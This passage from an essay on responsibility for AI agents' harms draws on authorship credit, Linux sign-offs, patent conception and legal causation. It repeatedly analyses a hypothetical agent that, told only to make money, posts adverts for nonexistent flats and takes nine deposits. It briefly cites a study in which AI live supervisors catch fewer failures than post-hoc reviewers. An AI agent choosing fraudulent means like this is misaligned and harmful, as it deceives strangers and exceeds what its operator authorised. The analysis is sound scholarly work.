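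| Granted access | Resources | The woman (lead), the company (supporting) |
| Executed the harmful step | Investigation | The agent |
| Reviewed it beforehand | Validation | Nobody |
| Approved it | Final approval under the ICMJE rule | Nobody |

The company has a supporting part in granting access because its software let the agent use the woman's accounts.

The most useful thing about the list is that it separates "set the goal" from "chose the means". Without that separation, one side in a dispute could describe an event as "she told it to make money" and the other as "it committed fraud", and both would be right. The list would also show the difference if the woman had written "advertise some flats, real or not". She would then appear in the row for choosing the means, and her position would be far worse.

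### What the list leaves out

Roles describe the work done, which is a poor guide to how much a contribution mattered. The agent did nearly all the work that weekend, while the woman's part took perhaps five minutes. CRediT's degrees of contribution don't help, because a supporting contribution can be indispensable. The company's part in granting access counts as supporting, yet no deposit could have reached the woman's account without the company's software. The list doesn't show whether a contribution made a difference to the harm, because that is a question about causation.

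Omissions are a bigger problem. The company may have contributed most to the fraud by not building a check, and this appears nowhere in the table. "Nobody" in the row for review is at least a hint that something is missing, but it applies equally to the woman, the company, the letting site and the agent's other customers, none of whom reviewed the adverts.

Adding a column for who was supposed to perform each role could fix this. The row for review might then read "nobody; the woman should have". That entry depends on a duty, which has to come from a contract, a law or a reasonable expectation, so it no longer only describes what happened. The column would still be useful if it included the source of each duty. It would then distinguish a company with a written policy of checking adverts from one that never promised to check them.

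Declarations of roles are also self-reported, and people who worked on the same paper often disagree about them. *Reliability of Disclosure Forms of Authors' Contributions* (Ilakovac, Fister and colleagues, 2007) studied papers submitted to the *Croatian Medical Journal*, comparing what the corresponding author declared about each colleague with what that colleague declared on the same type of form. The two declarations differed on at least one contribution for roughly two-thirds of the colleagues. These people had little reason to lie, so some of the disagreement must come from poor memory or from different ideas of what terms such as "designing the study" mean.

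People disclose AI use even less reliably. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed it. The number actually written with AI help must be many times higher.

For an agent's work, the interaction log can replace some of these declarations. It can show who granted access, what the agent executed and who clicked to approve. It is much less informative about review, because reading leaves little trace. If the log showed that the text of an advert was on the woman's screen for two seconds, that would be good evidence that she did not read it. If the text was there for ten minutes, she may have read it closely or left her desk.

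A signature can be just as uninformative. *Honorary and Ghost Authorship in High Impact Biomedical Journals* (Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of corresponding authors about articles that six leading medical journals published in 2008. About 18% of the articles had at least one honorary author, someone who had not done enough to qualify as an author. Many of these people presumably signed a form stating that they qualified.

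An honorary author's signature is poor evidence that she checked the paper, but by signing she still promised to answer for it, and she has no good excuse if she accepted the credit. An employee who must approve 300 of an AI agent's actions a day does have a good excuse, because his employer arranged the work so that he could not check them. Holding him to his signature would make him responsible for something he could not control.

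### Who suffers when joint work fails

Retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper because of error or misconduct, show what happens to co-authors when work they all signed turns out to be wrong. One measure is how often other scientists cite the co-authors' earlier papers. Those papers had nothing to do with the retraction, so a fall in citations suggests that scientists trust the co-authors less.

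*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that citations to an author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year after a retraction, compared with closely matched papers by other people. It found no such fall when the authors had reported the error themselves.

*The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2019) found that after a retraction, eminent co-authors' earlier papers lost few citations, while those of their less eminent co-authors lost many. The loss was especially large for people who had worked with someone eminent. The title refers to the Matthew effect, the tendency of famous scientists to get most of the credit for joint work.

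Jin and colleagues suggest that this could be a reasonable inference by readers. Scientists already know a lot about a famous colleague, so one bad paper barely changes their opinion, but that paper may be a large part of what they know about a junior colleague. The inference is still hard on a junior author who had nothing to do with the error.

Eminence does not always protect scientists when a paper is retracted. In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) studied faculty members at US medical schools and found that citations to their earlier work fell by about 10% on average after a retraction. Eminent scientists suffered more than others when the retraction involved misconduct, and about the same when it involved an honest mistake. Jin and colleagues made a different comparison, because they were interested in how a team's members share the damage.

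The retractions in these studies happened before CRediT existed, so they cannot show whether publishing each author's role would have protected the innocent co-authors. They suggest that people fall back on reputation when they don't know who did what. This might favour a famous AI company in a dispute with an unknown operator, although a court hears much more evidence than someone choosing which papers to cite.

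A co-author can also suffer for defending a colleague. In 1986, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore published an immunology paper with Thereza Imanishi-Kari and four others. A junior researcher questioned Imanishi-Kari's data, and Baltimore defended it through several investigations, including one by Congress. Cohen Ganot uses the case to argue that everyone who controls a publication must help prevent their colleagues' misconduct.

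Her account contains two mistakes that affect the lesson. Cohen Ganot writes that the investigations revealed misconduct by Imanishi-Kari, whom a federal appeals panel cleared in 1996. She also writes that Baltimore resigned from MIT, but he resigned from the presidency of Rockefeller University, in 1991. He lost that position for vouching for a colleague whom the panel later cleared. The case shows how much a person can lose by giving an undertaking, but it is weak support for penalizing co-authors for each other's misconduct.

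### The Linux kernel's sign-off

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. Thousands of people send changes to the maintainers who look after its parts. The kernel's rule on AI-assisted code is an unusually clear example of responsibility by undertaking, in which a person answers for work because they signed for it.

Every patch to the Linux kernel needs a "Signed-off-by" line with the name of the person submitting it. By adding the line, they certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. Each maintainer who passes the patch on adds their own "Signed-off-by" line.

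At a summit in late 2025, Linux kernel maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose their tools. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the written rule arrived with version 7.0. *AI Coding Assistants* in the kernel documentation forbids AI agents to add the sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the text. The person submitting the patch must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign it and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An AI assistant that finds a bug must not report it itself and must state what it could not build or test.

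The certificate covers the right to submit the code, not whether the code works. The AI rule is broader, because taking full responsibility includes answering for mistakes.

In the first version of the original rule, contributors were also to record AI involvement by adding an "Assisted-by" line that named the AI tool and model version. Some developers objected that this gave AI companies free advertising, and a later version reduced the required detail to the word "LLM", short for large language model. Replying to that proposal, Ryabitsev (2026) suggested adding what the model had done, as in "design, codegen, tests", which would have created a small taxonomy of contributor roles for code.

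The record was still incomplete. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in one development cycle (about 10%) included the disclosure line, while one maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors used language models. Some people did not know about the requirement, and others feared hostility if they admitted using AI. Jonathan Corbet's *coding-assistants* (2026) mentions that at least one maintainer was removing the lines before applying patches. Nobody had settled how much help required disclosure, and someone replied on the kernel mailing list that contributors could always deny using AI because there was no definite proof.

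In October 2026, a summit in Prague agreed to drop the line. The developer Jeff Layton had argued that the data was flawed and that nobody was sure why the project wanted it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thought contributors should understand their code whatever tools they used. By November, the documentation no longer included a request for the line. Maintainers still want to know how people made a patch, but the summit suggested putting this in the cover letter, which does not become part of the code's permanent history. The sign-off stayed, and Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes that the contributor remains fully responsible.

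The kernel project thus stopped recording what AI systems did but still required a promise from a human, because that promise does not depend on knowing how much of the code a model wrote. A contributor who hides her use of AI is just as responsible for the patch as one who admits it, so she gains nothing by lying about it.

Giving up the record could make it harder to learn from mistakes. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) complains that when someone finds a serious defect, nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI-generated code introduced it. This complaint is fair, because if one model often made the same error, maintainers would want to find every patch it had helped to write, and a list of human names would not help them. But with compliance at 10%, the old record would not have helped much either. Another project, Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, requires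 contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to list an AI tool as a co-author, according to a message in the kernel discussion.

"Full responsibility" also does not cover compensation. The kernel's licence disclaims any warranty, so a company that loses data because of a faulty patch will usually have no claim against the person who signed it. That person does owe the maintainers an explanation and a repair, and her reputation may suffer enough that they ignore her next patch.

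Signing off on a patch works as well as it does because the signer can read the patch first and decide not to send it. A paper's author can do the same. The woman with the rental agent could do neither. She had probably clicked to accept terms that made her responsible for whatever the agent did, but she clicked before there were any actions to review. A promise to answer for an agent that acts by itself would have to cover things the operator can judge in advance, such as which accounts it may use and how much it may spend. For riskier actions, such as taking money from strangers, the agent could stop and wait for a signature.

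### Linking liability to authorship

Journals connect authorship and accountability by agreement, but Cohen Ganot argues that the two are connected in principle because both depend on control. Copyright gives an author control over how others use a work, and tort law imposes duties on whoever controls a source of harm. She concludes that people who hold exclusive rights over a scientific paper should generally be liable for misconduct in it.

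Her more surprising conclusion is that an AI company could be a co-author, and bear a share of the liability, if its system contributed substantially to the research. The researchers would then be liable for the system's predictions only where they had enough control over it. She agrees that an AI system cannot be an author, but notes that journals' rules do not clearly exclude the company behind it.

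She illustrates this with a search for new antibiotics at MIT. The researchers trained a deep learning model on about 39,000 compounds labelled by their effect on MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium. They used the model to screen 12 million commercially available compounds and tested the most promising in the laboratory. The paper, published in December 2023, lists more than 20 people, but no AI company, as authors. Cohen Ganot considers this unsatisfactory because the researchers would have to answer for errors in a model they did not fully control.

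She then argues that the company could meet the ICMJE criteria. The model's predictions were a substantial contribution, and other models helped check them. The company could approve the final paper, perhaps implicitly, and as a legal entity it could be accountable. She thinks co-authorship would encourage AI companies to be more open about their models and to invest in research. To stop them from taking credit while avoiding liability, she wants courts to examine their contracts with researchers and cancel unfair terms.

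The antibiotic study is a poor example for her argument. By her own account, the researchers trained the model themselves and tried to work out how it reached its predictions. The software they trained, Chemprop, is open source and was developed at MIT. Their control over the model was incomplete, but no AI company had the control they lacked. A study that relied on a commercial language model would have been a better test.

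She also reads the ICMJE criteria generously. The second criterion covers drafting or reviewing the paper, but checking one model's predictions with another is part of the research. ICMJE allows a group to be an author, but the group must identify the members who can take responsibility. Implicit approval by a company that has not read the paper would also be meaningless.

A more general problem is that her rule would let companies avoid liability by declining credit. She points out that many AI providers already choose not to claim copyright in their models' output. A company that makes a defective microscope can be liable for the injuries it causes without being an author of anything, and the same should be true of a company that makes a defective model. Declining the rewards of authorship should not be a defence against liability, although someone who claims those rewards has a weak case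 for refusing the liability.

Her emphasis on control is still useful, and it resembles Mukherjee and Chang's question about who controlled the risk. The woman and the company could each have prevented the fraud, and that counts even if neither is an author of the adverts.

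## Finding who conceived the harmful act

A list of roles separates whoever set the goal from whoever chose the means, but it gives no reason to treat either as more responsible. Patent law does rank them, because it counts a person as an inventor for conceiving a solution, not for merely wanting one. In the rental case, the inventor's equivalent would be whoever thought of advertising flats that did not exist.

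### What counts as conception

In US patent law, conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. The leading US decision on conception concerns AZT, the first drug approved for treating HIV.

In late 1984, scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome found that AZT was active against two mouse viruses similar to HIV. The company could not test the drug on HIV, so on 4 February 1985 it sent a sample, labelled only "Compound S", to Samuel Broder at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose laboratory could test drugs on infected human cells. Two days later, before anyone had run that test, the company had drafted a patent application that described treating HIV with AZT and gave the doses. Broder telephoned on 20 February to say that the compound worked.

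Years later, two makers of generic drugs, Barr and Novopharm, argued that Broder and a colleague were joint inventors. Barr had a licence from NIH, so it could have sold AZT without Burroughs Wellcome's permission if NIH co-owned the patents. In *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.*, Judge Mayer (1994), writing for the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, ruled for Burroughs Wellcome on five of its six patents. He reasoned that the idea was complete before the NIH test because the draft application was detailed enough for a skilled person to follow, whether or not the company's scientists had good reason to expect the drug to work.

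The US government's lawyers defended this result before the Supreme Court, although NIH believed that its scientists were joint inventors. In *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, Days, Hunger and colleagues argue that Broder's team had been more than "a pair of hands" but had only confirmed that the invention worked. They treat the team's test as part of "reduction to practice", which means putting an idea into effect. They compare the case to that of Alexander Graham Bell, who was entitled to his telephone patent even though he had not transmitted intelligible speech when he applied.

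The sixth patent covered using AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. Broder reported that effect in July 1985, after a study of patients. The Federal Circuit sent this patent back to the trial court because it was not clear that the company's scientists had thought of the effect before he told them.

Burroughs Wellcome won on the other five patents because it had already named the drug, the disease and the dose. The goal of finding a treatment for AIDS would not have been enough. An inventor needs "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", according to the AZT decision, which the United States Patent and Trademark Office quotes in *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024). The guidance also cites the case of VerHoef, who was designing a harness to help his dog walk and saw that a cord had to connect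 to the dog's toes. A veterinarian suggested how to connect it. VerHoef could not patent the harness as its sole inventor, because the veterinarian had solved the problem he recognised.

### How large a contribution must be

Several people can conceive an invention together, even if they never meet and contribute unequally. US courts decide who qualifies by applying three conditions from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), known as the Pannu factors. A joint inventor must:

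1. contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when compared with the whole invention
3. do more than explain well-known ideas, or the current state of the field, to the real inventors

Anyone who fails one of these conditions is not an inventor. In *HIP, Inc. v. Hormel Foods Corporation* (2023), the Federal Circuit decided that David Howard, the head of HIP, was not a joint inventor because his contribution was too small. The food company Hormel had patented a way of precooking bacon by preheating it and then cooking it in a superheated steam oven. Howard said he had suggested preheating the bacon with an infrared oven. One of the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent protects, listed infrared ovens along with microwave ovens and hot air. But Manatt's *No Joint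 Inventorship When Contribution Is Insignificant in Quality* notes that the patent's description mentioned infrared heating only once, as an alternative to a microwave.

The first Pannu factor includes reduction to practice because of unpredictable fields such as biotechnology, where an inventor may have no settled idea of the invention until an experiment succeeds. Conception and reduction to practice then happen at the same moment. In one case that the USPTO cites, an inventor hoped that genetically altered yeast would produce particles of a certain size. His hope did not count as conception, because he did not know whether or how the yeast would do it. The AZT scientists were also unsure of success, but they could already describe every part of the treatment they claimed.

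### Inventions made with AI

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler filed two US patent applications that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office rejected them, and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit agreed, because the patent statute defines an inventor as an "individual" and that word ordinarily means a human being. The UK Supreme Court rejected Thaler's British applications in 2023. Neither decision settled what happens when a person invents something with an AI system's help.

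USPTO tried to answer that question in February 2024. It accepted that an AI system can do things that would make a human an inventor, and it applied the Pannu factors even if only one human had been involved. That person had to contribute significantly to every claim in the patent. USPTO added five principles:

1. Using an AI system does not prevent a person from being an inventor.
2. Giving an AI system a problem or a general goal is not enough, but wording a prompt so that it draws out a particular solution can be.
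3. Recognising that an AI system's output is valuable is not necessarily enough. Adding something significant to the output can be, and so, in some situations, can carrying out a successful experiment with it.
4. People who design, build or train an AI system for a specific problem, in order to obtain a particular solution, can be inventors of what it produces.
5. Merely owning or overseeing an AI system does not make anyone an inventor.

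The principle about people who build AI systems rests on a 2020 Federal Circuit decision about cancer drugs. Two scientists had helped discover how tumours use a certain protein to hold back the immune system. The court treated them as joint inventors of a treatment based on that discovery, although they had not thought of the treatment.

IPWatchdog's *The Real Danger of AI Developers Becoming Unwanted Co-Inventors* describes how a model's developers could become co-inventors of what its users discover. Suppose a company trains a model to design battery materials, and a university scientist uses it to find a new compound. The company's engineers might become co-owners of the scientist's patent without ever having heard of the compound. The makers of a general-purpose model would have a much weaker claim, since they are more like people who write a reference book.

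In November 2025, the USPTO withdrew all of this. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) classes AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or a research database. The Pannu factors now apply only between humans. When one person has worked with an AI system, an examiner considers only whether that person had every element of the invention in mind, clearly enough that carrying it out would take no more than ordinary skill.

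The change matters most for someone who types a goal into an AI system, reads the answer and understands it. Under the 2024 guidance she was probably not an inventor, because the idea came from the system. Under the 2025 guidance she arguably is one, because she has a complete idea in her mind and, under patent law, there is no other person she could have taken it from. The USPTO does not address this case directly, but it accepts that AI systems can "generate ideas" and still be tools.

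### When nobody can name the inventor

A patent must name all of its inventors, and in April 2026 the Federal Circuit decided what happens when this is impossible. In 2013 the owner of Fortress Iron, a company that sells railings, had the idea of selling cable railing as a pre-assembled panel. An employee sketched a design, but the cables in the prototype rotated when tightened. Hua-Ping Huang and Alfonso Lin, who worked for a quality-control company in China, suggested changes that solved the problem. According to the trial court (Northern District of Indiana, 2024), Huang's contribution was to make the openings and the cable fittings square. Fortress obtained two patents that named only its owner and its employee.

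Fortress later sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, for infringing the patents. Digger discovered what Huang and Lin had done, and Fortress agreed that both were inventors. Fortress found Lin and added his name. Huang had left his job in 2016 without providing contact details, and Fortress could not find him.

A US court can correct a patent's list of inventors only after giving notice and a hearing to everyone concerned. In *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc*, Judge Lourie (2026) ruled that this includes an omitted inventor. He rejected Fortress's arguments that Huang, the omitted inventor, had nothing to lose from being named and that naming one true inventor was enough. A patent that lists the wrong inventors is invalid if nobody can lawfully correct it, so Fortress lost both patents even though it was willing to name Huang.

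Fortress's lawyers, Storm and May (2026), asked the court to reconsider. In *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc*, they argue that the ruling lets any joint inventor destroy a patent by refusing to be named, even one who has signed away all his rights and joined a competitor. They mention in a footnote that Fortress searched again after the ruling and found Huang.

An invention made with AI may have no human inventor. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) considers a case in which a patent names a human inventor, but evidence in a lawsuit shows that an AI system conceived the whole invention. The owner would have no other person to name instead and would apparently lose the patent.

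A more common difficulty may be that nobody can tell who conceived the invention. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* points out that a prompt shows what problem someone wanted to solve, and an output shows only that a system produced something. Neither proves that a particular person had the solution in mind. But poor records also make a patent harder to attack, because a challenger must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it names the wrong inventors.

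If no human conceived an invention, the simple solution in patent law is to refuse or cancel the patent. Other people can then use the invention freely, and only the would-be owner loses. But finding that no human conceived a fraud does not undo the harm, and the nine people who paid deposits would still be short $7,200.

### Three instructions

To apply the conception test to a harm, an investigator replaces the claimed invention with the harmful act. The conceiver is whoever formed a definite idea of that particular act, complete enough that carrying it out would take only ordinary skill.

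Suppose the agent publishes the same false adverts and collects the same deposits in three cases. In the first, the woman tells it to advertise flats that do not exist and take an $800 deposit from everyone who replies. In the second, which is the original case, she tells it to make money. In the third, she only asks it to answer her emails, and it decides to raise money after reading a message about her overdraft.

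| What the woman supplied | Conceiver if AI systems can qualify | Conceiver if AI systems are tools |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and means | The woman | The woman |
| Goal only | The agent | Nobody |
| Neither | The agent | Nobody |

If she supplied both the goal and the means, she conceived the fraud, even though the agent wrote the adverts and persuaded nine strangers to pay. The agent's work took some skill, but so did Broder's test. Saying she never expected anyone to fall for it would not help her, because an inventor does not have to expect success either.

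The person who conceived the plan would also have to want the agent to carry it out. A crime novelist can conceive a fraud in full detail without intending anyone to commit it, and an engineer might write the same instruction to test an agent in what she believes is a simulation. Patent law doesn't need a test for this, because people who apply for patents want credit for their inventions.

If the woman said only "make money", she had a general goal and did not conceive the fraud. Many instructions fall between this and a complete plan, and the USPTO's 2024 remark about prompts that draw out a particular solution is useful for judging them. She might have written, "Make money from rental deposits, and don't waste time checking whether the flats are available." This steers the agent toward inventing flats without telling it to. One way to judge such an instruction is to ask how many lawful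 ways there were to follow it, and there are very few for an order to turn nothing into $7,000 by Monday.

The conception test gives the same result for "make money" as for "answer my emails", which seems wrong. The woman who asked for money wanted what the fraud produced and gave the agent a reason to look for it, while the woman who wanted help with her emails did neither. A rule that ignored this difference would also reward people for being vague. In experiments described later, people cheated more when they could give a machine a goal instead of telling it exactly what to do.

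The company that built the agent did not conceive the fraud under any of the three instructions, because it made a general-purpose product. If it had instead sold an AI letting agent trained to collect as many deposits as possible for each flat, its engineers would have had a particular harmful method in mind, even if they knew nothing about these nine people. The USPTO's 2024 distinction between building an AI system for a specific solution and merely owning one therefore works quite well for developers, although the USPTO has withdrawn it for patents.

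### What is useful for harms

The most useful practice to borrow from patent law is examining each claim separately. In the AZT case, the court could settle five patents and leave a sixth open because the same people may have conceived one use of a drug and not another. An investigator can divide a fraud in the same way. Suppose the woman had told her agent always to ask for a deposit. Landlords routinely do this. The adverts were wrong because the flats did not exist, so the investigator should look for whoever conceived the idea of advertising nonexistent flats.

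Courts can then use the Pannu factors to exclude people who contributed little to it. A friend who told the woman that flats in her city rent within hours was only explaining something well known. If she chose the figure of $800, she added a detail that the scheme could easily have done without, like Howard's infrared oven. But courts should be more careful about dismissing small contributions to a harm than to an invention, because someone who supplies one stolen password may add very little to a plan and still deserve serious blame.

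Inventors also cannot prove conception by their word alone. The Federal Circuit stated in *Stern v. Columbia University* (2006) that courts require corroborating evidence. According to Klarquist's *Patent Defenses*, a person who claims to be an omitted inventor needs evidence of a disclosure, made at the time, that would have enabled a skilled person to make the invention.

Someone who denies thinking of a harmful act needs the same support. If the woman says the agent thought of the fraud, the interaction log may confirm it. The agent's notes might describe the scheme on Saturday morning, while none of her earlier messages mention flats. But if she and the agent had been exchanging ideas for weeks, the log may not show whose idea it was. Mukherjee and Chang describe this problem of inseparable contributions.

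IPWatchdog advises inventors who choose among an AI system's suggestions to keep a record of the ones they rejected and why, because the choice shows what they understood. The same evidence would be useful after a harm. If the agent had offered the woman five ways to make money and she had picked the imaginary flats, a record of the four she rejected would make it very hard for her to claim she had not understood the plan.

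### Where the test fails

The conception test does not work for accidents. Suppose the agent advertises a real flat for its real owner, misreads the calendar and lets the flat to two families at once. No person or machine had the idea of letting it twice. Patent law deliberately excludes accidents, which makes sense for a system that rewards ideas. USPTO's 2024 guidance quotes a decision under which an "unrecognized accidental creation" is not conception. Tort law, however, deals mostly with accidents, and many people are careless because they did not think about a danger. If the company never considered an ownership check, the test does not cover that omission.

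The test also fails to deal properly with people who discover a harmful plan and let it continue. If the woman had looked at her account on Saturday, understood that the flats were imaginary and left the agent running, she would from then on have been almost as much to blame as if she had planned the fraud, because she knew about it and could have stopped it. The USPTO said in 2024 that merely recognising the value of an AI system's output does not necessarily make someone an inventor. That is reasonable for deciding who deserves a patent, but it would understate her blame.

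The principle that overseeing an AI system does not make anyone an inventor is even less suitable for deciding who is responsible for harms. A supervisor who contributes no ideas has no claim to credit, but if her job was to check the agent's adverts and she never opened them, her inaction is the reason to blame her.

The test fails most seriously in the case in the table, where an agent chooses the means and no person can be identified as having conceived the harmful act. Calling the agent a tool and holding the woman responsible for what she did with it does not solve this, because she did not choose the fraud, whereas someone who hits a person with a hammer has chosen where to swing it. If a court attributed the agent's choice to her merely because she was using the agent, she would be just as guilty after saying "answer my emails" as after describing the whole scheme.

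Treating an AI system as a tool does little damage in patent law, where it may give a human more credit than she earned. In an investigation of a harm, it would leave out one of the most important facts, that the agent could have made money in many ways and chose a dishonest one. The company needs to know this to fix the product, and a court needs to know it to judge whether the company should have added a check. An investigator should therefore record that the agent chose the means, even though the law cannot punish it or make it pay.

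### Acting through an innocent agent

Under criminal law, a poisoner who asks an unsuspecting nurse to give a patient "medicine" that kills him is guilty of murder, as though the poisoner had given it himself. Lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent, using "agent" in the older sense of someone who acts for another person. The Model Penal Code, on which many US states have based their criminal law, applies the same rule to anyone who causes an innocent person to act and has the state of mind the crime requires. A federal statute similarly covers anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if they did it themselves.

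The woman who told her AI agent to advertise imaginary flats would be guilty under the federal rule, and prosecutors would not have to establish whether the agent has a mind. The Model Penal Code refers to an innocent "person", which an AI system is not, but a court could reach the same result by treating the agent as the instrument she used.

This rule improves on the conception test in two ways. First, guilt does not depend on who had the idea, so a poisoner who copied his plan from a novel or a chatbot is still guilty. Second, the required state of mind depends on the crime. Recklessness is enough for some kinds of manslaughter, so a manager who let an AI agent run a crane, knowing that it might well kill someone, could be guilty of a death that nobody planned.

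Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which the woman who said only "make money" did not have. She might still be guilty if she was wilfully blind to what the agent was doing. In the patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a person counts as knowing a fact if she believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If the woman had noticed an angry email from a would-be tenant on Saturday, guessed the reason and turned off her notifications, a jury could treat her as though she had known.

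In the original case, she did not look until Monday. That is careless, but it is neither intention nor wilful blindness, so a criminal court would probably acquit her of fraud. The nine people could still sue her or the company for carelessness, but they would have to prove that it caused their loss.

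## Testing whether each contribution caused the harm

Carelessness makes someone liable for the nine lost deposits only if it also caused the loss. Courts usually decide this with the but-for test, under which conduct is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Robertson (2009) describes the court's task as imagining that the defendant had behaved properly and asking whether the victim would probably have escaped the injury.

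The test compares what happened with what would have happened if a party had acted carefully. There would have been no fraud if the woman had never started her agent, but starting an agent is not careless in itself. The court would instead ask what would have happened if she had given a narrower instruction, if she had looked at the adverts on Saturday, or if the company had built the ownership check. The answer could be different for each of these.

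### When either cause would have been enough

Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. Each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned down anyway, so under the but-for test neither fire is a cause, and the owner gets no compensation from either person. The same problem could arise if two operators' AI agents flooded a small letting site with fake adverts at the same moment, and either operator's adverts alone would have crashed it.

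In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a case about merging fires, the Supreme Court of Minnesota let a jury hold the railway liable if the fire from its engine was a substantial factor in the damage. Many courts then began using "substantial factor" in any case with several causes, although the phrase gives a jury no way to tell which factors are substantial. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, repeats another scholar's remark that the phrase is "not so much a test as an incantation", and argues that it was never meant to replace the but-for test in such cases. The latest Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law, has dropped the phrase, and in 2021 the highest court of Massachusetts abandoned it for most negligence cases.

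Richard Wright, a law professor, proposed a more exact fix in 1985. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts that he built on earlier work by Hart and Honoré and defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. To test the first fire, the investigator lists some actual conditions, such as the first fire, the dry weather and the wooden walls, and leaves out the second fire. Those conditions were enough to burn the house, but would not have been without the first fire. The first fire is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second.

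The NESS test also covers contributions that are neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose the letting site crashes at 5,000 fake adverts an hour and three agents send 3,000 each. The site would still have crashed if any one of them had sent nothing, and no agent could have crashed it alone. But any two were enough together, and each was necessary to its pair, so all three are causes under the test. Weigand objects that such results can make a defendant liable for conduct that was neither a but-for cause nor sufficient by itself. The alternative seems worse, since three careless operators would escape liability for a crash they plainly produced together.

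### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The NESS test needs care when one cause produces the harm before another can. If a second agent's adverts arrive a minute after the first agent has crashed the site, they play no part in the crash, even though they might also look sufficient to cause one.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, deal with such cases by writing the mechanism down as equations. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simplified version. A model *M* contains variables and the equations that connect them, and a context *u* fixes the background facts. Then *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

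- **AC1:** (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) and (*M*, *u*) ⊨ φ.
- **AC2:** There is a set of variables *W*, with actual values *w*, and another possible value *x*′ of *X*, such that (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ.
- **AC3:** *X* is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in that model and context, the arrow means "set to", and ¬ means "not". The supposed cause and the outcome must both have happened. If the investigator changes the supposed cause while holding some other facts as they were, the outcome must disappear. The cause must also include nothing superfluous. When there is nothing to hold fixed, the definition is the same as the but-for test.

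In Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first. The but-for test fails to identify her throw as a cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because the investigator cannot make the outcome depend on it by holding fixed any fact about what happened. Likewise, the agent whose adverts reached the letting site first caused the crash, and the late agent did not.

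When either of two fires would have been enough to burn a house down, the definition treats the pair as the cause and each fire as only "part of a cause". If the model also includes a variable for whether the house burned from one fire or both, each fire becomes a cause in its own right. Halpern considers this an advantage, since someone who includes the mechanism presumably cares about it. In a lawsuit, each side would have a reason to present its own model.

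Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on them. The most useful practice a court can take from these definitions, without settling that debate, is to state which facts it holds fixed when it asks what would have happened if something had gone differently.

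### Reviews that nobody carried out

A skipped review can be a cause under any of these tests, provided the investigator specifies what should have happened instead. In January 1966, three night watchmen who had been vomiting after drinking tea went to a London hospital. The doctor did not examine them and told them, through a nurse, to go home. One died of arsenic poisoning that day. In *Barnett v. Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, the judge found that the doctor had been careless but rejected the widow's claim because treatment would not have come in time to save her husband.

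An omission can also cause only part of a loss. If six people had already paid by the time the woman should have looked on Saturday, a careful look would have saved only the other three deposits. Her failure to look would then have caused $2,400 of the $7,200 loss.

A reviewer may miss a mistake during a run that an expert later finds in the log. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Canale and Soulis tested language models on failed runs by agents in a simulated back office for an online shop. In one test, a model read the whole run, knowing that it had failed, and replaced one action. In another, the model watched the run unfold without knowing whether the run would fail, and could replace one action before something irreversible happened, such as a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing runs afterwards but the worst of five live supervisors,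 scoring 14.5 points lower live than afterwards on the same failures. The reviewers were AI systems, but a human reviewing a run live would also not know the result.

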